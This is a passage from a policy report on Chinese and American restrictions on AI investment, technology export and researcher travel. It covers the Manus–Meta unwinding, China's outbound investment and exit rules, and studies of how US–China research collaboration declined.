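Unwinding the deal took months. In June Meta cut Manus off from its data systems, and the founders were looking for $1 billion to buy the company back, according to Stan's *Meta cuts Manus off from data systems, begins unwinding deal* (2026). In August Manus told users that it would delete some of the data they had created since the purchase. By early September it was independent again under its founding team, as TechNode's *Manus resumes independent operations after Meta deal collapses* (2026) reported, and it was still based in Singapore. Its ownership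 was unsettled in the latest accounts, and China Money Network's *Manus Resumes Independent Operations After China Blocks Meta’s $2 Billion Deal* (2026) mentions talks that could make Tencent the largest shareholder.

Beijing's order forced Meta to give Manus back, but it could not erase everything Meta had learned. Meta had owned Manus for more than five months before it cut the data link, so its engineers had time to learn from the Manus team. Nobody outside the two companies knows how much the engineers learned.

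The case also makes American screening harder to judge. The US rules gave Manus a reason to leave China, and an American company would have kept Manus's team and technology if Beijing had not intervened. Counting the deals that screening blocked would leave out that gain. Other founders now have less reason to follow Manus, because Beijing has shown that it will act against a company that has moved to Singapore, and the US proposal of October 2026 would also cover more relocated companies.

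### Technology that travels with Chinese investment

The State Council, China's cabinet, published its outbound investment regulations on 1 June, and they took effect a month later. They apply when a company or resident in China acquires ownership, control or similar rights in a business abroad. Like the US programme, they cover investment going abroad, but they restrict the help that comes with an investment much more directly.

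Under Article 13 of the English text published as *Regulations of the State Council on Foreign Investment*, investors may not transfer controlled technology abroad by:

- sending technical staff to another country;
- organising people to work there;
- giving technical guidance across the border;
- arranging training across the border.

The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) says some Chinese investors may previously have considered these activities a legal grey area. Another law firm, Freshfields, points out that the article covers the work of combining two businesses after a deal closes. Chinese officials have therefore regulated what American officials call intangible benefits, whereas the US rules restrict the deal but not the advice.

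Chinese ministries' rules determine which outbound investments need approval and which the investor only has to file. The government also keeps a catalogue of technology exports. Nobody may export the technologies it prohibits, and exporters need a licence for those it restricts, according to CGTN (2025), a Chinese state broadcaster. Officials can also review any outbound investment that may affect national security, as well as later sales of the assets.

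| Situation | What the Chinese rules require |
| --- | --- |
| A Chinese company opens an AI subsidiary abroad | Approval or filing, depending on the ministries' rules |
| It sends engineers there to pass on a prohibited technology | The company may not do this |
| It sends them to pass on a restricted technology | An export licence |
| It sends them to pass on an unlisted technology | No technology licence, but officials may review the investment |
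| A founder living in China sells an overseas AI company | A security review, if the sale may affect national security |
| An engineer resigns and takes a job abroad without investing | Article 13 does not apply, but technology export rules still do |

The provision on later sales closely fits a case like Manus. *Beijing clarifies outbound investment rules after Manus deal block* (Cheng, 2026) links the regulations to that dispute, although officials had been preparing them through several rounds of consultation.

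The penalties are mild by American standards. An investor who makes a prohibited investment must stop, sell the stake and give up any gains. If the investor refuses, the fine is 0.5 to 1 per cent of the investment, or $10 million to $20 million on a $2 billion deal. The maximum US fine is at least twice the value of the deal. The forced sale and a ban on investing abroad for up to three years are more serious threats than the fine.

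The detailed rules became stricter on 1 December, when the NDRC's revised measures took effect. The measures expand the duties to report, file and seek approval, and cover more kinds of investor, according to China Briefing's *New China ODI Measures in Effect 1 December* (2026).

### The proposed list of AI technologies

Article 13 restricts only what the export catalogue lists, so the October draft of the catalogue could matter more for AI than the regulations themselves. It would add 40 technologies, 14 of them to the prohibited list and 26 to the restricted one. The AI entries range from large models to agents. PBS News' *China says it will curb tech exports, including AI* (2026) reports that the draft would prohibit exports of:

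- the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data;
- AI agents designed for highly sensitive settings, such as national defence.

China could restrict exports of models with at least 2 trillion parameters, or with certain world-leading capabilities. Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8-Max are both above that size. On its own, a parameter threshold would be easy to avoid by building a slightly smaller model, but the capability test makes that harder. The threshold will also probably become outdated, as the US thresholds for training compute did.

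The draft exempts technology that is already public through open-source release or academic papers, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026). This exemption resembles the fundamental research exclusion in US law. EconoTimes' *China Drafts Controls on 23 AI Technologies, Separates Service Access* (2026) explains that the draft also exempts some digital services, so a foreign customer could keep using a Chinese model over the internet without receiving the technology behind it.

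Suppose a developer in Hangzhou sends five engineers to its Singapore subsidiary to help train a model with 3 trillion parameters. If the draft takes effect, the company would probably need a licence for the unpublished methods they explain, even if nobody copies a file. The engineers could present a published paper in Singapore without a licence, but they could break the rules if they answered a question about failed experiments that the paper doesn't describe.

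### When the government can stop someone from leaving

The exit and entry regulations, which the government published on 31 July, allow two relevant kinds of exit ban. One applies to citizens whose illegal activities abroad have endangered national security, and lasts six months to three years from their return. The other applies to people whose violations of rules such as those on export control or technology trade "may endanger" industrial or technological security (*Regulation of the State Council on Exit and Entry Administration*, 2026, translated by the newsletter Sinocism).

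The commerce ministry or another central department decides whether to impose a technology-related exit ban, and the regulations set no time limit. Officials must give the person written reasons and explain how to challenge the decision, unless notice could affect national security or a criminal investigation. Someone in a security case might therefore not learn of the ban until they reach the airport.

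Song and Guan (2026), of the Chinese law firm Han Kun, write that an engineer's job or employer is not enough to justify an exit ban. They add that an older law already provided a basis for exit restrictions, so the reported ban on Manus's founders did not depend on the new regulations. These regulations explicitly tie exit bans to technology, and they can become broader without amendment because each technology that officials add to the export catalogue creates new ways for an engineer to break the rules.

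A Chinese columnist quoted by Asia Times (2026) wrote that the words "may endanger" mean officials won't wait for harm. That is true of the second condition but not the first, because a ban still requires a violation. However, a department that both finds the violation and imposes the ban has a lot of discretion.

*China Will Restrict Exit for Technology Cases from September 15* (Hamamoto, 2026) compares the regulations with American and Japanese law, which control the transfer of technology to foreigners but do not stop people who hold the technology from leaving. Hamamoto, who works for a Japanese company that sells export control software, concludes that only China controls departure. That is true of the three countries he compares, but Taiwan already requires some people with publicly funded technology to get permission to visit China. As of 6 November, Hamamoto had found no detailed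 implementing rules and no reported exit ban under the technology clause.

### Reports of travel approval and refused capital

The reported restrictions go further than the published ones. Bloomberg reported in May that AI staff at Alibaba and DeepSeek needed approval to travel abroad, and in September that such rules also covered some employees' families. *Beijing further tightens exit-and-entry rules* (2026) attributes the limits on senior engineers to fears that Western companies were poaching the best people.

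The exit regulations do not create such an approval system, so if the reports are right, it must rest on other rules, employers' policies or informal instructions. Song and Guan distinguish an employer's internal approval from a formal exit ban, which border officers enforce. An engineer whose employer refuses a trip might still be able to board a plane, at the risk of losing her job. But an approval rule can affect every senior engineer before anyone has broken a law, so it could keep far more people at home than formal bans.

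The reports that officials told AI start-ups to refuse American capital are harder to confirm. The outbound investment regulations contain no such order, since they mainly govern Chinese money going abroad. Article 25 lets officials bar a foreign investor from China, but only in response to conduct such as harming Chinese security or discriminating against Chinese investors. Any general instruction to refuse American money would therefore be informal or rest on another rule.

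DeepSeek's checks on who was behind its investors are only weak evidence for the reports, because its founder had his own reasons to be selective and American funds had to consider their own government's rules before investing. The reports are plausible, especially after the Manus order, but no published document shows how many start-ups received such an instruction or whether it allowed exceptions.

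### Beijing's reasons and its critics

Chinese officials present the outbound regulations as a response to growing geopolitical risk and to foreign governments that treat Chinese investors unfairly. They described the retaliation powers as "protective and defensive measures", according to Tracking People's Daily's *Breakdown & Analysis of China's New Outbound Investment Regulations*. The commerce ministry said the draft catalogue was also meant to prevent misuse and keep AI under human control. Cui Fan, a Chinese trade professor, told Global Times that the catalogue would help stop other countries from "cherry-picking" advanced Chinese technology while they restrict China's own research.

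The argument for China's controls is much the same as the American one. China once mostly imported technology and had little to lose from its spread, but it now leads in some fields.

Beijing also points to similar powers abroad. Global Times' *New exit-entry rules facilitate lawful cross-border travel, won’t restrict normal activities* (2026) notes that the US State Department can refuse a passport to someone whose activities abroad are likely to cause serious damage to national security. The immigration authority told the newspaper that study, business and tourism would continue as normal. An unnamed professor at a Chinese police university said the technology clause did not target academic exchanges.

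These comparisons are partly fair. The published exit rule applies to individuals who have broken a law, and other governments also restrict some people's travel. But the rule lets a ministry impose an open-ended ban, sometimes without telling the person. The approval rules that Bloomberg reported would be much broader than the American passport power, and the official defence does not address them.

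Critics focus on how much discretion the laws give officials. *Tracking People's Daily* suggests that Beijing could use Article 13 for political leverage, for example by stopping a Western company from moving skilled Chinese staff and suppliers to another country. In China Money Network's *China Strengthens Oversight on Overseas Investments in Key Tech Sectors* (2026), Alicia Garcia-Herrero, an economist at the French bank Natixis, warned that the outbound regulations could reduce Europe's access to Chinese AI expertise. In the same report, James Zimmerman, chairman of the American Chamber of Commerce in China, thought it was too early to expect companies to change their relationships with Chinese partners much.

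### Effects on people and funding

There is little evidence yet of the measures' effects, because the published rules are only months old and companies have no reason to announce how many trips they have refused.

Companies' caution will probably affect more researchers than formal bans do. Song and Guan advise companies to include foreign travel in their export control checks, with written records and clear limits on what core technical staff may discuss. They also recommend a review before a departing employee joins a foreign competitor or takes part in joint research abroad. A company that follows this advice may decide that sending a senior engineer to a conference isn't worth the paperwork, even though the law allows the trip.

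The effect on conference attendance would be the easiest to measure. Analysts could count how often Chinese researchers presented their accepted papers in person before and after May 2026, and compare company staff with university staff, whom the reported rules at Alibaba and DeepSeek would not cover. A fall in both groups would more likely come from visa refusals or travel costs than from the rules.

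China's exit controls could leave it with fewer AI researchers, the opposite of what Beijing wants. A Chinese researcher in California who is thinking of going home now has to consider whether she could leave again. If the controls kept five researchers a year from moving abroad but discouraged ten of the 200 who would otherwise have returned, China would have five fewer researchers than without the controls. Losing even one returnee like Yang Zhilin, the founder of Moonshot, could outweigh several successful exit bans.

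China's controls may slow the spread of American expertise to China more than some American controls do, and may also make foreign companies hesitate to hire engineers in China for jobs that require travel.

Chinese AI companies do not seem short of money overall, since they raised more in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025. But that period ended before the outbound regulations took effect, and the total includes large rounds for established companies. A young start-up may have lost both an American investor and the prospect of a sale to a company like Meta. That would lower what its founders can expect to earn, and perhaps what Chinese investors will pay for a share.

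### Which government stopped the deal?

Americans can now invest in a Chinese AI company only if both governments allow it. If American investment falls, each government can claim that its own rule worked, but both may be overstating their rule's effect.

Suppose American funds would have made 100 such deals without any restrictions. The US rules alone would stop 80, Chinese pressure alone would stop 70, and 60 of those deals are the same. Together they stop

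80 + 70 − 60 = 90.

If the United States repealed its rules while Chinese pressure continued, only 20 deals would return, even though the US rules appear to stop 80. If Chinese pressure ended and the US rules stayed, only ten would return. The more the two sets of restrictions overlap, the fewer deals would return if only one government lifted its own.

The US programme began well before China's 2026 measures, but the timing only helps a little to separate their effects, because investors may have anticipated both governments' moves.

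A better test would use companies that only one government restricts. The current US rules do not cover Chinese start-ups that train small models for unlisted uses. If American investment in those start-ups fell after Chinese officials began telling founders to refuse it, but similar European investment did not, Beijing's pressure would be the more likely cause. The test needs a reliable date for the Chinese instructions, but nobody has published one. It will also stop working once the US proposal takes effect, because the ban would then cover those start-ups too.

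## What security restrictions have done to international research

China's controls on its own researchers are too recent for anyone to have measured their effect on science, but the American record is longer. Since 2018, federal investigations, visa refusals and funding rules have made it riskier for scientists in the United States to work with colleagues in China. Economists have compared the scientists most exposed to these pressures with similar scientists elsewhere. Nearly all of this evidence concerns rules other than investment screening, but it shows how researchers and universities react when a government treats foreign contacts as a danger.

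### The promise to leave open research alone

In 1982 the Pentagon and the National Science Foundation sponsored a study of whether the Soviet Union was gaining military technology through American universities. The National Academies' *Scientific Communication and National Security* (1982) is usually called the Corson report after the panel's chair, Dale Corson, a former president of Cornell University. The panel found that a lot of American technology had reached the Soviet Union, but very little of it through universities or open publication. On campuses, the panel worried most about the "know-how" that visitors gain by taking part in a research project for a long time.

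The panel recommended no limits on university research unless the technology met all four of these conditions:

- it is developing rapidly, and basic findings soon lead to applications;
- it has direct military uses, or it has both civilian and military uses and involves production techniques;
- Soviet access would bring a significant military benefit in the near term;
- the United States is the only source, or the other sources are friendly countries with equally secure controls.

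If China is substituted for the Soviet Union in the four conditions, frontier AI training probably meets the first three. Academic AI research usually fails the fourth, because Chinese labs are also a major source of AI methods. A training method that only one or two American companies know could meet all four, but university researchers rarely have access to such methods.

Even for projects that met every condition, the panel proposed fairly mild limits unless classification was warranted. The government could bar citizens of certain countries from the project and would have 60 days to request changes to a manuscript, but the university would keep the right to publish.

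President Reagan's administration drew on the report in National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189), the *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information* (1985). The directive says that the products of fundamental research should remain unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible". If national security requires secrecy, the funding agency should classify the work, and should make that decision before awarding the grant. In 2010 the Pentagon issued guidance to its departments supporting this policy, according to UIDP's *Contract Accord 7*, a guide to contracts between universities and companies.

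The promise covers only federally funded research at universities and laboratories, and it allows other restrictions that Congress has enacted. Export control law is one source of these restrictions, and the pending bills on research ties would add more. *Continuing debate over science and secrecy*, an article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, warned of a loophole in the directive and its cover memorandum.

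### When AI research loses its protection

The fundamental research exclusion applies the same principle to export controls. The exclusion depends on the terms of the research, so two laboratories can run the same experiment and only one may qualify. Under BIS's rules, a sponsor can check a manuscript for confidential information it supplied without affecting the exclusion, but a broader veto suspends the exclusion until the veto ends. Federal funding does not guarantee the exclusion, according to Stony Brook University's *Fundamental Research*. The University of California warns its researchers that they may need a licence if they sign a confidentiality agreement covering controlled information, or use controlled technology to provide a service instead of doing research.

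Industry-funded AI work can easily fall outside the exclusion, because the company often contributes things it wants to keep secret. Suppose a developer gives a university team access to its training code and an unreleased model, under a contract that forbids the team to publish anything about how the company trained the model. The team's paper on the model's mistakes may still qualify for the exclusion if the company checks it only for company secrets, but the training code does not, so letting a Chinese doctoral student on the team read the code would be a deemed export.

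A university may not need a licence for AI training code, because the US control list concentrates on chips. But BIS's *Deemed Exports* lists universities among the typical users of deemed-export licences.

Losing the exclusion matters more when the partner is on the Commerce Department's Entity List, which names foreign organisations that need a licence to receive American goods and technology. Beihang University in Beijing is on it. An American professor can send Beihang a published AI paper, but would generally need a licence to send unpublished training code from an industry project, even if the code is too ordinary to appear on the control list.

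### Scientists in the United States

The US Justice Department started its China Initiative in November 2018 to fight economic espionage. Many of its cases concerned academics who had allegedly failed to disclose Chinese posts or income in grant applications. *Caught in the Crossfire* (Xie, Lin and colleagues, 2022) reports that the department investigated about 150 academics and prosecuted about two dozen. One was Gang Chen, a mechanical engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, whose research group broke up after his arrest in January 2021. Prosecutors dropped all the charges against him a year later, and the department ended the initiative soon afterwards.

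The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of American medical research, began its own investigations in August 2018. By July 2021, it had investigated at least 214 scientists, mostly because of links to China.

Several studies have looked for effects on scientists who were never investigated, a far larger group than those who were. *The impact of US–China tensions on US science* (Jia, Roberts and colleagues, 2024) compares 35,140 life scientists in the United States who had written at least one paper with a colleague in China between 2010 and 2014 with 78,086 whose foreign co-authors worked in other countries. After 2018, the scientists with co-authors in China published 2.1 per cent fewer biomedical papers than the comparison group's trend would predict, and citations to their papers fell by 10.1 per cent. The gap appeared in 2019, before the pandemic. In interviews,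 scientists described lost funding, fewer Chinese students and a reluctance to start new projects with China.

The fall in citations could mean that the scientists' papers got worse. But Chinese scientists also began to cite American work less, so some of the drop may reflect a smaller readership.

*Pivoting as an Adaptive Strategy to Geopolitical Tensions in U.S. Science* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) covers scientists across science and engineering, including computing. It compares 6,926 who had written at least three papers with Chinese colleagues to 13,685 similar scientists who had collaborated only with other countries. After 2019, the scientists with Chinese ties received 17.5 per cent less federal funding a year. By the end of 2021, 8 per cent of them had stopped publishing, compared with 5 per cent of the others. Many changed their research topics, which helped them keep their funding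 in less sensitive fields but not in fields such as nanotechnology and electronic sensors.

Some of the funding was probably lost because scientists stopped applying for it. Xie and colleagues surveyed 1,304 researchers of Chinese origin at US universities in the winter of 2021–22. Among those who had held federal grants, 45 per cent wanted to avoid applying for another. Most of this group said they feared legal liability for a mistake on a form. Across the whole sample, 72 per cent did not feel safe as academic researchers and 61 per cent had thought about leaving the country. The respondents were volunteers, which Xie and colleagues acknowledge probably exaggerates the fear.

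An earlier survey of scientists at leading universities, the Committee of 100's *Racial Profiling Among Scientists* (2021), found that 16 per cent of those who had recently done research involving China had ended or suspended a collaboration early. The most common reason was that they wanted to keep their distance from Chinese partners because of the China Initiative.

Scientists also seem to judge research more harshly when it involves China. *The China Penalty Is Quietly Reshaping American Science*, from the Stanford Center on China's Economy and Institutions, summarises a 2026 study that found this bias in all four fields it tested, including robotics. Even scientists who had worked with China showed it. Repealing a law might not remove the bias, since no law requires it.

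### Scientists in China

*Scientific Isolation?* (Aghion, Antonin and colleagues, 2025) studied the same period from the Chinese side. It compared two groups of Chinese researchers: those who had often co-written papers with Americans but never with Europeans, and those who had often done so with Europeans but never with Americans. After 2018, citations to the first group's work fell by 6 per cent, and the number of papers it published in top journals fell by about 9 per cent.

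The affected researchers did not find equally good replacements. When an American leaves a team of four, the team loses little if someone equally able takes over, but it might lose a quarter of a paper's worth of work if nobody does. Aghion and colleagues estimated that the loss in top-journal papers was about four times the Americans' share, as if each American had been essential to the paper. By their rough calculation, Chinese researchers would have published about 72,000 top-journal papers in 2021 without the restrictions, instead of 60,000. The restrictions reduced China's total output by only about 4 per cent, and its strong growth continued.

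This is some of the best evidence for research controls, because it suggests that ending joint work set Chinese scientists back. But each affected scientist in the United States lost about as much, at least in the life sciences. The studies also cover science in general, and a drop in good chemistry or medicine papers is weak evidence about military AI. Aghion and colleagues note that a similar study by other researchers found a considerably smaller effect.

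Flynn, Glennon and colleagues (2024), in *Building a Wall Around Science*, found no significant fall in the number of papers by scientists in China who had relied heavily on American research, compared with those who had relied on British research. This is compatible with the findings of Aghion and colleagues, who measured the quality of papers by people who had worked with Americans, whereas Flynn and colleagues counted papers by people who had read and cited American work. A scientist in Shanghai can still read a colleague's papers after the colleague stops answering questions about them. If AI works the same way, ending a partnership will slow the Chinese partner more than access to published results will help it, but most Chinese AI developers now have experienced colleagues at home.

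### Students and visas

Flynn and colleagues also used online CVs to follow students. Between 2016 and 2019, ethnically Chinese students became 15 per cent less likely to start a doctorate in the United States, and those who did became 4 per cent less likely to stay afterwards. More of them went to other English-speaking countries. The change began before the China Initiative. It also affected ethnically Chinese students from outside China, whom no visa rule targeted, so hostility must explain part of it.

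President Trump's visa proclamation of May 2020 came after the period Flynn and colleagues measured. By September the State Department had revoked more than 1,000 visas under it, and researchers at Georgetown's CSET estimated the proclamation would affect 3,000 to 5,000 would-be graduate students a year. In May 2025 Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, promised to revoke Chinese students' visas aggressively, including those of students in "critical fields". Within weeks Trump said Chinese students were welcome, and in August he spoke of admitting 600,000. A doctorate takes about five years, so even a threat the government soon drops could persuade a student to choose Toronto over California.

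Recent evidence on recruitment is weaker. In The Wire China's *The AI Science Separation* (2026), a computer science professor at an American public university said that applicants from Tsinghua and Peking universities had become very hard to find. Better opportunities in China may explain some of that. In a survey of 1,000 NIH-funded researchers reported by ITIF (2026), a Washington think tank, 14 per cent said that immigration policies had forced people to turn down offers from NIH-supported labs. The question covered recruits from every country.

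More established scientists are leaving as well. Times Higher Education's *Top scientists lead growing exodus of Chinese academics from US* (2026) counted more than a dozen very prominent Chinese scientists who left American posts for China in 2026. However, Xie and colleagues found that the number of returning scientists had been rising steadily for years before 2018, so the restrictions may have sped up a movement already under way.

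### Joint papers in AI

Marina Zhang, of the University of Technology Sydney, analysed 1.4 million publications from the past 25 years and found that the US–China partnership in AI peaked in 2019, according to The Wire China. The joint share of papers has since declined. Stanford's AI Index, which used a different count, found that the number of joint AI papers still grew in 2021, but by only 2.1 per cent, the slowest growth since 2010.

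The share of papers written jointly can fall even when researchers keep working together. If Chinese and American researchers still write 1,000 joint papers while the total grows from 10,000 to 20,000, the joint share halves although no partnership has ended. China's output in computing has grown about that fast. Researchers based there led 40 per cent of the 40,000 articles that the Association for Computing Machinery published in 2025, double their share in 2020.

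The counts also depend on how authors describe their jobs. A paper can count as a US–China collaboration because one author has a post in each country. *Changes in co-publication patterns* (2022), which covers all fields, found a sharp fall in such dual posts between 2018 and 2021. Some scientists may have dropped a second title but kept the same collaborators.

### Observed losses and simulated ones

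Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Sino-US S&T Frictions and Transnational Knowledge Flows*, studied the patent applications that American and Chinese applicants filed in each other's countries from 2015 to 2020, across about 39,000 narrow fields. After the first US tariffs of January 2018, American applications in China fell by about 5 per cent overall, and Chinese applications in the United States hardly changed. But American applications fell steeply in 11.8 per cent of the fields, and Chinese applications in 8.6 per cent.

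Yang and colleagues put the falls in those fields at 66 and 45 per cent, but they treated logarithmic coefficients as percentages. The usual conversion gives roughly 48 and 36 per cent. They also grouped fields by how much applications changed, which tends to produce some groups with dramatic falls, and they found dramatic rises in other fields. Tariffs, export controls and other measures overlapped in these years, and Yang and colleagues do not try to separate their effects. Patent applications also show where a company wants legal protection, which is only loosely related to what its engineers have taught anyone.

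These changes happened, whereas the much larger losses in Esposito's study are simulated. Esposito also simulated the future of publicly funded American research that has not yet led to a patent, and found that complete isolation would reduce the number of projects expected to end in American patents from about 61,400 to 39,100.

Scientists' actual behaviour has been much closer to Esposito's mildest case than to complete isolation. Flynn and colleagues report that the share of Chinese papers' references going to American work fell by 4 to 7 per cent after 2016, while American scientists cited Chinese research as readily as before.

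### The NeurIPS reversal

In March 2026 the AI conference NeurIPS excluded some Chinese institutions. Its new handbook said the organisers could not provide "services", including peer review and publication, to people representing sanctioned entities, according to Caixin Global's *Top AI Conference Tightens Sanctions Compliance, Snaring Chinese Tech Giants* (2026). The China Association for Science and Technology, an influential national body, condemned the rule and withdrew travel funding for the conference. NeurIPS reversed the decision within four days.

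Accounts of the rule's scope differ. Yicai Global's *China Science Body Condemns NeurIPS Over Alleged Politicization* reported that the rule applied to entities on the Treasury Department's main sanctions list, which included about 873 Chinese entities. In its apology, NeurIPS (2026) said the handbook had linked to a government tool covering far more restrictions than the conference had to follow, and blamed a misunderstanding with its lawyers.

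The database included the Chinese AI companies Megvii and CloudWalk, according to The Wire China. In 2021 the Treasury Department had put both on a list that bars Americans from trading their securities but does not restrict publication of their papers. The handbook therefore seems to have turned an investment restriction into a ban on publication. That restriction predates and is separate from the outbound investment programme, but the mistake shows how an investment rule can affect open research when an organisation applies it too broadly.

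The correction did not undo all the damage. CAST still refuses to count NeurIPS 2026 papers as achievements when it assesses scientists, and a Chinese researcher told The Wire China that many colleagues had decided not to submit papers. NeurIPS opens in Sydney on 6 December, with people from Peking University and the Chinese company Ant Group on its organising committee. Chinese institutions presented more papers than American ones in 2025, so a sharp fall in Chinese papers this year would suggest that the boycott worked. Nobody could tell from the accepted papers alone how much of the fall came from the American error and how much from CAST's decision to continue the boycott after the correction.

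### How investment screening could reach universities

Joint AI research peaked four years before President Biden signed his order on outbound investment screening, so screening did not start the decline. The studies of scientists' careers and output measure reactions to events between 2016 and 2019, so they cannot show whether the outbound programme has reduced academic work since January 2025. Nobody has measured the programme's effect on universities, though it could still affect them in several ways.

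The most likely explanation is caution. "Everyone tends to overreact in order to be on the safe side," the computer science professor told The Wire China. University lawyers may face an investigation if they approve an unlawful project but seldom face any consequences for blocking a lawful one. The cost of legal advice also weighs more heavily on small projects. Suppose a university would have to pay outside lawyers $15,000 to confirm that the investment rules do not cover a project with a Chinese institute. It would probably pay for the advice if the project were worth $2 million, but cancel a $20,000 workshop.

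Joint campuses raise harder questions. Duke University, for example, runs Duke Kunshan University with Wuhan University and the city of Kunshan. If an American university puts new money into an AI laboratory on such a campus, a lawyer could reasonably ask whether the university is building operations in China or contributing to a joint venture. The answer would depend on the campus's legal form and on what the laboratory develops.

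Sponsored research is safer, because a university that accepts a Chinese company's money is not investing in the company. That changes if a start-up is short of cash and offers the university shares instead. Spin-off companies create the same problem later in a project, when the inventors want to own part of the business. A professor who expects this problem may choose a partner in another country from the start.

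The programme could also leave fewer places for joint research. Company laboratories in China often work with local universities and publish the results. If the proposed rule stops American companies from opening new laboratories there, some collaborations will never begin, even though the rule does not mention joint papers. This is probably the largest direct effect screening could have on open AI research.

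Researchers could test for these effects by comparing university partnerships that involve shares or jointly owned laboratories with those that involve only joint papers, before and after January 2025. If the first group shrank much faster, screening would be a plausible cause. If both shrank equally, visas, funding rules or general suspicion would be more likely explanations.

### Limiting the damage

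The Treasury Department could reduce these effects without giving up its main restrictions.

| Safeguard | Where it would help most | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Express exemption for open research | Ordinary university collaboration | Companies may try to pass off commercial work as research |
| Binding answers before a project starts | Joint campuses and other unusual arrangements | Slow if the department has few staff |
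| Clear technical definitions | Deciding which partners and projects the rules cover | A definition can be clear and still far too broad |
| Exemption for small stakes received as licence fees | University spin-offs | The inventors may still pass on know-how |

An express exemption should come first, because it would barely weaken the programme. The rules already exclude ordinary collaboration, so the exemption would mainly give cautious lawyers explicit wording to rely on. The department could borrow the export control definition of fundamental research, which universities already know how to apply. It should probably limit the exemption to universities and other non-profit bodies, because a company laboratory can publish its work and still train future competitors, as Microsoft's laboratory in Beijing did.

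A binding answer from the department would help only if it arrived before the grant deadline. The department could, for example, promise to reply within 30 days and allow low-risk projects to proceed if it doesn't.

Defining what to restrict involves a trade-off between simplicity and precision. In 1982 the Corson panel complained that the government's list of militarily critical technologies ran to about 700 pages, some of them classified, so the people who had to obey it could not read all of it. The proposed ban on investment in any Chinese AI developer is much easier to understand, but it would also cover a university spin-off that reads medical scans. A narrower definition would spare more research but need frequent revision as the technology changed.

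The exemption for small stakes could follow the existing treatment of listed shares. A university could accept, say, 5 per cent of a spin-off in return for a patent licence, provided it took no board seat and no special access to information.

The Corson panel also wanted the government to keep a regular count of the restrictions it placed on scientific communication. Universities could similarly count the lawful projects they drop because of the investment rules and record the reasons. Databases of published papers cannot supply that count, because projects dropped at the start do not produce papers.
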